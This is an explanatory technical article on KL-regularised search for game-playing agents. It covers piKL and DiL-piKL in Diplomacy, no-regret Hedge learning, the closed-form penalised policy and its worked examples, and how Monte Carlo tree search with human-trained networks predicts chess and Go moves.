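# Planning for reward while staying close to human behaviour: KL-regularised search and its no-regret guarantees

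## Background: imitation, self-play and regret

KL-regularised search is a method for choosing actions in games and other settings with more than one agent. The agent plans for high reward, minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from a model of how people act. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

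Researchers, mostly at Meta AI, built the best-known versions of KL-regularised search for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to DiL-piKL for no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk to one another.

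Both algorithms are meant to address weaknesses in the two usual ways of training such agents, imitation and self-play. An agent trained to imitate people predicts their moves well but tends to play worse than they do. Self-play can produce a very strong agent, but when the game requires cooperation, the agent may settle on habits that no human partner shares.

### Basic terms

At any moment a game is in some state, such as a chess position. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. When the players act, each receives a numerical reward, which in chess is zero until the game ends, and the game moves to a new state. The value function V(s) is the total reward a player can expect from state s onwards, given every player's policy. In large games, a neural network estimates this function.

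In search, an agent choosing a move simulates possible continuations, scores the states they lead to with the value function, and uses the scores to improve on the move its policy would have suggested without search. A best response is a policy that maximises a player's expected reward when the policies of all other players are fixed.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy π to predict the actions in recorded human play. Each training example pairs a state s with the action a that a person chose there. Training adjusts π to maximise the sum of log π(a|s) over all pairs, without using reward.

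### Where imitation falls short

Chess offers the best measurements, because online sites publish enormous numbers of games together with the players' Elo ratings (roughly 500 for a beginner, 3000 for the strongest professionals). Maia is a family of chess models, each trained to imitate players in one rating band. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared Maia with Stockfish, a conventional engine, and Leela, an engine trained by self-play. The Maia model trained on 1900-rated players correctly predicted 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players. This was the worst mismatch between training and test ratings, but it equalled the best result of either engine at any skill level. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version, Maia-3, reaches 57.1% without search.

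Policies trained to imitate strong players tend to play worse than those players. Jacob and colleagues observed that the strongest of the original Maia models, cloned from players rated 1900 to 1999, plays clearly below the level of a 1950-rated player except in the fastest games. In Go, clones of top experts and masters had not got past the middle expert ranks on online servers. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports 7,483 online games between human volunteers and several chess systems. One system was a pure imitation policy that took the opponent's rating as an input and aimed to match it. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500.

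The shortfall is therefore a problem of imitating strong players, and a model that imitates weak players can outplay them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. A cloned policy approximates the average of the policies behind its data. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so sampling from that average cannot achieve a higher expected reward than the best of those policies. Choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote, which removes the mistakes that individuals make at random. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outplay them.

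Voting cannot supply calculation. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) kept Maia-3 fixed and trained a small network to correct its predictions using a chess engine's evaluations. The correction reduced prediction error (measured as negative log-likelihood) by 4.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 11.9% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and by 21.9% for those above 3000. The top band contains only 105 players, but predictions improved for 91% of them. The engine helped most in positions where Maia-3's top predicted move had a tactical refutation and the human had avoided that move.

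An older explanation is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the clone into a state that is rare in its data, where it is more likely to make another. In the standard analysis, the lost reward can grow with the square of the game's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with the logarithmic objective given above, the lost reward need not depend on the game's length, provided that total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of candidate policies is not too complex. However, their main results assume that this class contains the expert's policy, which looks doubtful when the network picks a move in a single pass and the expert calculates many moves ahead.

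Clones also go wrong when their inputs leave out something that affects how people act. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two otherwise matched models, one with access to the players' clocks and one without. Compared with the engine's choice, human moves lose an average of 0.60 pawns when time is ample and 1.36 when it has almost run out. The model without the clock played too weakly when time was ample and too strongly when it was short, by about 0.15 pawns. The model with the clock stayed within a few hundredths of a pawn of human play throughout. A penalty for deviating from a cloned policy pulls an agent towards whatever the clone has learned, including averages over situations in which people play differently.

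### Self-play and the problem of conventions

Self-play means training an agent by having it play copies of itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, justify it using the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium policy secures the best result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. It therefore does not matter which equilibrium the training finds, or what the human opponent is used to.

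When players have something to gain from coordinating, it matters a great deal which convention an agent has learned. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, such as driving on the right, and in game theory each of them is a separate equilibrium. An agent that has learned one equilibrium may do badly with partners who follow another, even though each is stable when everyone follows it. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Cars trained only with each other could settle on any rule for who goes first, and it would work until they met a human driver who followed a different one. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that more computing power does not help, since agents that developed a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

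Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the argument in three small simulated worlds:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents crossed a grid, earning 1 for each goal reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 separate training runs two conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent moved from one group into the other earned much less.
- **Language.** A speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks was the goal, using any of 20 symbols. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes, and pairs trained separately could not communicate.
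- **Stag Hunt.** Two agents could gather plants safely for a small reward or hunt a stag together for a large one. Self-play never found joint hunting, because hunting pays badly while the partner is still incompetent at it.

They then added a small imitation term to the self-play objective, fitted to a few observed actions of the group the agent would join. In the traffic game, 20 observations, two per agent, were enough for training to settle on the group's side of the road, though far too few to train a competent driver by imitation alone. In the Stag Hunt, a moderate number of observations often led to joint hunting. The groups in these tests were artificial agents with settled conventions, so the results are little evidence of how well the approach copes with the variety of real people.

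Studies of cooperation with people give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested agents in a simplified version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that model. The pattern was the same but weaker with real users. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a review of work on the cooperative card game Hanabi, concludes that agents' scores with other AI agents do not necessarily predict how well they cooperate with humans.

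A recent result complicates the case against self-play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as program code and refine them using only feedback from self-play. The policies achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners on two benchmarks, including a newer version of Overcooked. But the language models had already learned a great deal about human behaviour from text, and for Hanabi the researchers also described the human players' conventions to the agents.

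### Measuring departure: the KL divergence

Write τ for the anchor policy, the fixed and usually behaviour-cloned policy from which an agent should not stray too far. The KL divergence of π from τ in a given state is

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

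Suppose people choose action A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and an agent chooses each half the time. Then D(π‖τ) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats. Swapping the policies gives D(τ‖π) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats, so KL divergence is not symmetric.

The two directions of the divergence can give very different values. An agent that always plays A has D(π‖τ) = log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11, while D(τ‖π) is infinite because people sometimes play B. Always playing B gives D(π‖τ) = log 10 ≈ 2.30, the largest value possible with this anchor. piKL uses D(π‖τ), which stays small when the agent drops rare human actions but becomes infinite when it adds an action that people never choose.

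### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

Regret compares what a player earned over many rounds with what the best single fixed policy would have earned against the same behaviour by the others. If u_t(a) is the payoff of action a in round t, and π_t is the policy used in that round, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max over π of Σ_t Σ_a π(a) u_t(a) − Σ_t Σ_a π_t(a) u_t(a).

With ordinary payoffs, the best fixed policy can always be a single action. This is no longer true when the payoff includes a KL penalty, because mixing actions may reduce the penalty. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round, R(T)/T, goes to zero whatever the other players do.

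Always playing the action that has earned most so far is not a no-regret rule. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows why no deterministic rule can be, and so why a no-regret player has to randomise. In each round, an adversary who knows the rule can give the action it is about to choose a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The rule then earns nothing, while some fixed action earns at least half the maximum.

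Hedge does so by giving each action a probability exponential in its past payoff:

π_t(a) ∝ exp(η × total payoff of a so far),

where the learning rate η sets how fast the policy reacts. The papers on DiL-piKL write the exponent as Q(a)/κ, with Q(a) the average past payoff and κ a temperature that falls as rounds accumulate. In a four-round example of Hartline's with two actions, the weight of an action doubles each time it pays 1, which corresponds to η = log 2.

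| Round | Payoff of A, B | Weights of A, B before the round | Probability of A, B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |

Hedge earns 1.7 in expectation and either fixed action earns 2, so the regret is 0.3, or 0.075 per round. Hartline gives an upper bound on regret per round of 2√(log k / T) for k actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, where T is the number of rounds and the learning rate is suited to T. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is less than 0.017.

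Hedge belongs to a family of algorithms called follow-the-regularised-leader (*A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, 2026). Each round, it chooses the policy that maximises past payoff plus a bonus for entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. piKL-Hedge instead draws the policy towards human behaviour.

A planning agent usually simulates the rounds. Bakhtin and colleagues run Hedge for all players in a simulation of the current turn, using a learned value function to calculate the payoffs. The agent then makes one real move based on the outcome.

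### Which equilibrium no-regret play reaches

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every game, even with only two players. No-regret learning generally leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions such that no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carry on as before. The players' actions may be correlated, as drivers' actions are when they watch the same traffic light. Hartline shows that the players have no regret exactly when the observed frequencies of their joint play form such an equilibrium, because the two conditions are the same set of inequalities.

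In two-player zero-sum games, even the weaker notion, coarse correlated equilibrium, gives a Nash equilibrium when each player switches to their average policy. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) gives a short argument. When a player commits to a fixed action, only the overall frequencies of the opponent's actions affect the result, so the opponent might as well be playing their average policy independently. Now suppose both players switch to their average policies. If this made one of them better off than in the joint play, that player would already have had a profitable deviation, and if it made them worse off, the opponent would have had one. The switch therefore leaves both payoffs unchanged, and neither player can gain by deviating from the averages. If neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from the joint play, neither can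 gain more than 2ε by deviating from the averages.

The guarantee applies to averages over all rounds. The policies in individual rounds may never stop changing, as when two rock-paper-scissors players keep responding to each other's last move.

With more than two players, or when players share interests, the average policies can also fail to form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two drivers meet every day on a narrow road. Each earns 2 if both keep left, 1 if both keep right and 0 otherwise. If they keep left on odd days and right on even days, each averages 1.5 a day. A driver who always kept left while the other alternated would average 1, and one who always kept right would average 0.5, so neither driver has any regret. But their average policies, in which each independently keeps left half the time, are not a Nash equilibrium, because each driver would average 0.75 and either could raise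 this to 1 by always keeping left.

The zero-sum guarantee does not cover Diplomacy, which has seven players, although Bakhtin and colleagues report that Hedge often comes close to a Nash equilibrium in practice. Even reaching a Nash equilibrium would not settle which convention to follow. For the two drivers, always keeping left and always keeping right are both equilibria, and a regret bound does not favour the one local people use.

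## The penalised objective and its solution

When several conventions are equally good, the KL penalty favours the one people use. The simplest case is a single decision in which the other players' policies stay fixed. Let Q(a) be the total reward the player can expect after choosing action a. The player looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π‖τ).

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the penalty, which subtracts λ units of reward for each nat of divergence from the anchor policy τ. As λ increases from zero to very large values, the player goes from maximising reward alone to imitating the anchor. Jacob and colleagues give every player in a game a utility of this form, as do Bakhtin and colleagues. In repeated play, Q changes as the other players adapt, but the objective has the same form in every round.

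### Deriving the best policy

The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

The formula multiplies each action's probability under the anchor by a factor that grows exponentially with its expected reward. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

To prove it, write Q(a) as λ log exp(Q(a)/λ). The two terms of the objective then combine into one:

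−λ Σ π(a) log( π(a) / [τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)] ).

The expression in square brackets equals Z π*(a). Taking Z out of the logarithm gives

objective = λ log Z − λ D(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. Its value is λ log Σ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), and any other policy falls short of this by λ times its divergence from π*.

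Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, used this rearrangement for whole sequences of actions. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), had already obtained the same kind of solution with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for optimising under a constraint, which here is that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives log(π(a)/τ(a)) = Q(a)/λ + constant, which is the same formula in logarithmic form.

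The optimal value λ log Z is a smoothed version of the maximum. It approaches the highest Q(a) among actions with positive probability under the anchor as λ shrinks, and the anchor's expected reward as λ grows. The optimal value is never below that expected reward, because playing the anchor carries no penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose a player has three actions with expected rewards Q = (0, 0.5, 1), and people choose them with probabilities τ = (0.70, 0.29, 0.01), so the best action is also the one people choose least often.

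| λ | Best policy | Expected reward | Divergence from anchor (nats) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.58, 0.40, 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.21, 0.63, 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.003, 0.16, 0.83 | 0.92 | 3.58 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 4.61 | 1 |

One action becomes more probable than another when its extra reward exceeds λ times the logarithm of the ratio between their anchor probabilities. People choose the first action 2.4 times as often as the second, and log 2.4 is about 0.88. The second action is worth 0.5 more, so it becomes the most probable once λ falls below 0.5/0.88, or about 0.57. People choose the second action 29 times as often as the third, and log 29 is about 3.37. The third action is worth another 0.5, so it becomes the most probable once λ falls below 0.5/3.37, or about 0.15.

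Between those two values, the agent most often plays the second action, which is neither the most common human choice nor the most rewarding one. Moving from the anchor to the policy for λ = 0.25 triples the expected reward and raises the KL divergence from the anchor by 0.69 nats. Lowering λ further to 0.1 adds a similar amount of reward but raises the divergence by another 2.9 nats, because the new policy relies on an action that people almost never choose.

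### Choosing the penalty weight

The best policy depends on Q and λ only through the ratio Q(a)/λ. Doubling every reward and doubling λ leaves it unchanged, so λ has to be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. Jacob and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 0.1 in Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, and from 0.5 to 50 in Hanabi, where the estimated values can run from −25 to 25. A weight of 0.1 in Diplomacy is a tenth of the range and a weight of 10 in Hanabi is a fifth, so the Hanabi weight is only twice as large relative to the range.

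Even the range is only a rough guide, because the effect of λ depends on how much the available actions differ in value in a particular position. The agent plays almost exactly like the anchor if these differences are much smaller than λ, but the same λ may let it depart far from the anchor when one action avoids a disaster.

We can instead set a limit on the divergence and work out λ from that. *Keep Doing What Worked* (Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues, 2020) maximises expected reward subject to an average divergence of at most ε nats. The solution has the same form as before, with a temperature η in place of λ, and an optimisation routine finds the η that corresponds to ε. A limit in nats does not need adjusting when the scale of the rewards changes. In the example, a limit of 0.69 nats gives the same policy as λ = 0.25, and it would still give that policy if every reward were ten times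 larger.

A fixed weight may work just as well in practice. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) compared a fixed weight with one adjusted during training to keep the distance between policies within a limit, measuring that distance with something other than KL divergence. The fixed weight performed slightly but consistently better. With the limit recommended for an earlier method, the adjustable weight kept rising, which implied that the learned policy almost never met the limit.

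In games with many moves, one must also decide whether Q should include future penalties. Wu and colleagues distinguish a value penalty, which subtracts future penalties from the value function, from policy regularisation, which penalises only the choice of the current policy. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (2025), these are still the two common approaches. The Diplomacy search of Jacob and colleagues uses policy regularisation, since its value network has no penalty built in.

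### The anchor as a prior

The formula for π* has the same shape as Bayes' rule. The anchor is the prior, exp(Q(a)/λ) takes the place of the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. For any two actions a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) × exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ).

In the example, people choose the first action 70 times as often as the third. At λ = 0.25, the third action's extra reward of 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by e⁴, or about 55, so the first action ends up only 1.3 times as likely as the third.

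Kappen and colleagues used this correspondence to solve planning problems with standard methods of statistical inference. In one problem, four blocks are stacked in a tower at one of four positions on a ring, and the task is to rebuild the tower on the opposite side by moving one block at a time to a neighbouring position. The anchor is a process that moves blocks at random. The researchers calculated the probability of each move, given that this process started with the original tower and ended with the rebuilt one. Since the goal is equally far in both directions, the first block is equally likely to go left or right.

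When the anchor is a model of people, the correspondence is only formal, because the "likelihood" does not come from an observation and Bayes' rule does not determine λ. Papers on game-playing programs also call a policy network's output a "prior", but Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that the word has no Bayesian meaning there.

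As with any prior, an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, however large its reward. This can be useful in control problems, where Kappen and colleagues give physically impossible transitions a probability of zero. But with a human anchor, a zero may mean only that the action never appeared in the data.

Neural networks normally give every action some positive probability, so a more common problem is a badly estimated small probability. Suppose that in the example the network gave the third action a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 and added the difference to the first action. At λ = 0.1 the agent would play the third action about 5% of the time instead of 83%. Errors of this size are hard to rule out, because behaviour cloning has little data on rare actions. The Diplomacy search also considers at most 30 likely actions for each player, and the agent cannot play any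 others.

### Reversing the divergence

The penalty could instead use D(τ‖π), with the two policies swapped. Grill and colleagues give the solution in that case:

π(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the number, larger than every Q(a), that makes the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 0.1 the reversed penalty changes the policy in the example from (0.003, 0.16, 0.83) to about (0.07, 0.06, 0.87). The first action keeps 7% of the probability despite having the lowest reward, because the reversed penalty makes it expensive to abandon something people do often. The second action never becomes the favourite at any value of λ. The favourite switches directly from the first action to the third at about λ = 0.51.

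The reversed penalty also allows actions that people never choose. If the anchor were (0.70, 0.30, 0), the agent would never play the third action under the original penalty, but would play it about two-thirds of the time under the reversed penalty with λ = 0.25.

Grill and colleagues show that the tree search in programs such as AlphaZero approximately solves the reversed problem, while piKL-Hedge uses D(π‖τ). Jacob and colleagues chose D(π‖τ) because it simplified the theory and the programming. They report that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having some reasonable regularisation. This is plausible when people play strong moves fairly often, but the example shows that the choice of direction can matter when a strong move is rare.

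### Uniform and moving anchors

Several other reinforcement learning methods use a KL penalty with a different anchor. If the anchor τ is uniform over n actions, D(π‖τ) equals log n minus the entropy of π, so penalising divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes this equivalence for control problems. Rewarding entropy in this way is called entropy regularisation, and its solution is π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/λ).

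*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between reward and penalty with two options and an anchor that favours neither. Nearly always choosing the better option earns the most reward but incurs the largest penalty, and the best compromise is to choose it with probability 0.73. The formula gives this probability when the better option is worth exactly λ more than the other.

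With a uniform anchor, a more rewarding action is more probable whatever the value of λ. In the three-action example at λ = 0.25, the policy would be about (0.02, 0.12, 0.87), compared with (0.21, 0.63, 0.16) under the human anchor. A uniform anchor makes the agent's choices more random without changing this order, so it cannot lead the agent towards a human convention.

Trust-region methods use a moving anchor, the agent's own policy before the latest update, to stop any single training step from changing the policy too much. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method of this type, usually clips the change in each action's probability instead of adding a KL penalty, but its anchor moves in the same way.

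A moving anchor gradually loses its connection with the starting policy. If Q stays the same and training starts from τ, the policy after k penalised updates is

π_k(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(kQ(a)/λ),

which is what a single update with weight λ/k would give. In the example, four updates at λ = 1 produce the policy for λ = 0.25, and ten produce the policy for λ = 0.1. With enough updates, the agent maximises reward alone.

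Starting from a human policy is therefore not enough to keep an agent close to it. Bakhtin and colleagues found that self-play starting from an imitation policy still moved away from the equilibria that people play. Some methods combine the two kinds of anchor. Siegel and colleagues penalised departures from a model of the recorded behaviour and separately limited the size of each update. Language model training often does something similar.

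### From control theory to modelling people

The objective comes from control theory, where the anchor describes how a system moves when nothing steers it. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces one line of this work to the mathematics of quantum mechanics. It credits Hilbert Kappen with showing in 2005 that a class of control problems with random noise can be solved by averaging over possible paths. In Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, the noise acts as a temperature, much as λ does here. Kappen and colleagues later showed that this method is a special case of control with a KL penalty.

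Todorov's version concerns systems that move between a finite number of states. The controller can change the probability of each transition but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains why some such penalty is necessary. Without one, a controller that could choose any probabilities would send the system to the state with the lowest cost every time.

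The main attraction of the KL cost was that it made the calculations easier. Ordinarily, the value of a state depends on the best choice there, which depends on the best choices at all later states. With the KL cost, the exact solution replaces each maximisation. If λ = 1 and τ(s′|s) is the uncontrolled probability of moving from s to s′, the value function satisfies

exp V(s) = exp r(s) × Σ τ(s′|s) exp V(s′),

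where r(s) is the reward in state s. This is a linear equation in exp V, which standard numerical methods solve quickly. Todorov also derived a learning algorithm from it. In his tests it matched Q-learning, a standard method, on a small problem and learned faster on a larger one.

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, adopted the penalty for a different reason. The agent has to estimate Q from the recordings, and its estimates can be far too high for actions that rarely appear there. Maximising reward then selects those overestimated actions, and the agent cannot discover the mistake by trying them. Wu and colleagues addressed this by subtracting from the objective a multiple of the learned policy's divergence from a cloned policy. In tests with four simulated robots, most variants of the method learned policies that performed much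 better than the partly trained policies used to collect the data, as measured before the researchers added noise to those policies.

The choice of divergence can matter. *BRAC+* (2021) compared the KL divergence with maximum mean discrepancy, which measures distance using samples from the two policies. KL generally gave better results, and the gap was very large on two tasks whose data mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. On those tasks, maximum mean discrepancy did no better than behaviour cloning because it hardly penalised actions that neither the mediocre nor the expert demonstrators took. Records of human play often contain a similar mix.

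Siegel and colleagues raised a different problem with mixed data. An anchor copied from all of it also pulls the agent towards the bad behaviour. They instead fitted the anchor only to the stretches of recorded behaviour that did at least as well as the current policy was expected to do. This suits an agent meant to perform well, but it would be wrong for predicting people, because the model also has to capture their mistakes.

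AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached expert human level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, applied the penalty in large-scale self-play. Its training began from policies that imitated people and penalised departures from those policies. According to Jacob and colleagues, the stated aims were to help exploration and preserve diverse strategies. In a game as long as StarCraft, random exploration is unlikely to find a workable strategy, and human play offers many to start from. Bakhtin and colleagues likewise report that earlier KL penalties towards human policies mostly served to help exploration or reduce the amount of experience needed.

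Some researchers had already used the objective to describe behaviour. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018) modelled an animal as maximising reward minus the KL divergence from the passive dynamics of its environment. Piray and Daw proposed that human and animal brains plan in a similar way, with a penalty for departing from a default policy. This would explain why habits can persist when they no longer serve a person's goals. Most of their simulations used a uniform default policy, and the tasks were small.

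Jacob and colleagues used an anchor learned from large numbers of human games and applied the penalty while searching for each move. The resulting policy can be used both to predict what people will do and to choose the agent's own move. It combines the human habits that behaviour cloning captures with the planning that a cloned policy lacks. In Diplomacy the penalty applies to every player in the search, so the agent plans for opponents who also look ahead but stay fairly close to human play. The researchers could vary λ without retraining the networks, and they judged each value by how well the resulting policy predicted human moves and how strongly it played.

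In offline reinforcement learning, the penalty compensates for errors in Q, so an agent with perfect estimates could do without it. A model of people still needs the penalty, however accurate its estimates, because people make mistakes and follow conventions that the rewards alone do not determine.

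## Tree search in chess and Go

In chess and Go, an agent can plan under a KL penalty without a new algorithm, because the usual search method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), already applies one implicitly. MCTS, which AlphaZero uses, explores continuations suggested by a policy network. If that network is trained to imitate people, the search stays close to human play, and a single constant controls how close. Jacob and colleagues tested this before studying Diplomacy, where MCTS does not work because players move simultaneously.

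### How the search works

MCTS builds a tree of possible future positions. It needs a policy τ and a value function V, which here runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In the human-like version, both come from a network trained on human games. Each pass through the tree, or playout, has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, choose a move with the rule given below, go to the position it leads to, and repeat until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree.
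2. Add the new position to the tree and estimate its value with V.
3. For every move along the path, increase its visit count N(a) by one and update Q(a), the average value of the playouts that went through that move.

In step 1, the PUCT rule chooses the move with the highest score

Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + N(a)),

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position, and Q(a) is from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy considers likely. It shrinks as the visits to a move accumulate, and the constant c sets its size. A move with no visits has no Q(a) yet, so Jacob and colleagues give it the average for the moves already tried.

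After the last playout, the program chooses its real move with probability proportional to the visit counts. It is therefore more likely to choose a move that people often play or that leads to good positions.

### Why visit counts approximate a penalised policy

As mentioned earlier, Grill and colleagues showed that this kind of search approximately solves the penalised problem with the reversed divergence, D(τ‖π). To see why, let k be the number of legal moves, and let π(a) = (1 + N(a))/(k + N) be the share of visits that went to move a, with one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. The PUCT score then becomes

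Q(a) + λ τ(a)/π(a), where λ = c√N/(k + N).

This is also the derivative, with respect to π(a), of the objective

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(τ‖π).

Each playout therefore goes to the move whose probability is most worth increasing. At the optimum, all the scores equal the same number α, which gives π(a) = λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), the solution for the reversed penalty in the previous section. The search selects moves this way at every position in the tree, so it also models the opponent as planning ahead while staying fairly close to human play.

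The match is approximate because visits are whole numbers and the value estimates change during the search. If the optimal policy stayed fixed, no move's share of the visits would differ from its optimal probability by more than (k − 1)/(k + N).

Jacob and colleagues used 50 playouts per move, one of which evaluates the current position, leaving N = 49. Go can have as many as 362 legal moves, so adding one visit per move could add far more visits than the 49 actually made. In an appendix, they therefore drop the added visits by setting k = 0, which gives λ = c√49/49 = c/7. With k = 362, the formula would give about c/59. The main text describes λ as proportional to c√N, but the derivation requires it to fall roughly as 1/√N. The paper also prints a plus sign before the divergence, where the derivation requires a minus sign.

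A longer search therefore has a weaker penalty unless c increases too. With 100 times as many visits, c would have to be ten times larger to keep λ the same.

Suppose people choose move A 60% of the time and move B 40%, but A has a value of 0 and B a value of 0.3. With c = 2, λ is about 0.29, and the formula gives A a probability of 36% and B 64%. If the values stay fixed, the PUCT rule gives A 17 of 49 visits (35%) and B 32 (65%). Raising c to 10 means A remains more likely, at 55%, while lowering c to 0.5 reduces A's probability to 13%.

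### Predicting human moves

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used three of the original Maia models, each trained on roughly 10 million games from the website Lichess. Maia1100, Maia1500 and Maia1900 imitate players rated 1100 to 1199, 1500 to 1599 and 1900 to 1999, respectively. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games played from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. Even without search, this network matched the best earlier result on professional games.

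The table gives top-1 accuracy, the percentage of positions in which the model's first choice was the move the human played. The chess tests left out the first ten half-moves of each game and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The last two columns give the percentage score of the model with search against the same model without it. Each setting was tested over 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

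| c | λ | Maia1100 | Maia1500 | Maia1900 | Go model | Score, Maia1900 | Score, Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 57.8 | – | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 51.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 58.1 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 51.3 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 58.3 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 58.1 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 57.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 |

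Search improved prediction for all four models when c was large enough. Maia1100 gained only 0.2 percentage points, about twice the standard error, but Maia1900 gained 1.1 points.

Accuracy falls when c is too small because slight differences in estimated value then outweigh human habits. The estimates come from a few dozen playouts and an imperfect value function, so some of the differences are not real, and a person may not notice the ones that are. Strong play is also a poor guide to human moves. Jacob and colleagues tested versions of KataGo, an open-source Go engine trained by self-play, that ranged from upper-amateur to superhuman strength, and these predicted only 35% to 43% of professional moves.

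Search improves predictions most for stronger players, probably because they plan further ahead and respond to smaller differences in value. The best settings fit this explanation, with c = 5 for the two weaker Maia models and c = 2 for Maia1900. Search also helped more when players had longer to think. It improved Maia1900's accuracy by 0.8 points in three-minute games without extra time per move and by 2.2 points in 15-minute games with 15 seconds added per move, although the second estimate has a standard error of about 0.6. Maia1900's accuracy without search was similar in both, so the slower games were not simply easier to predict.

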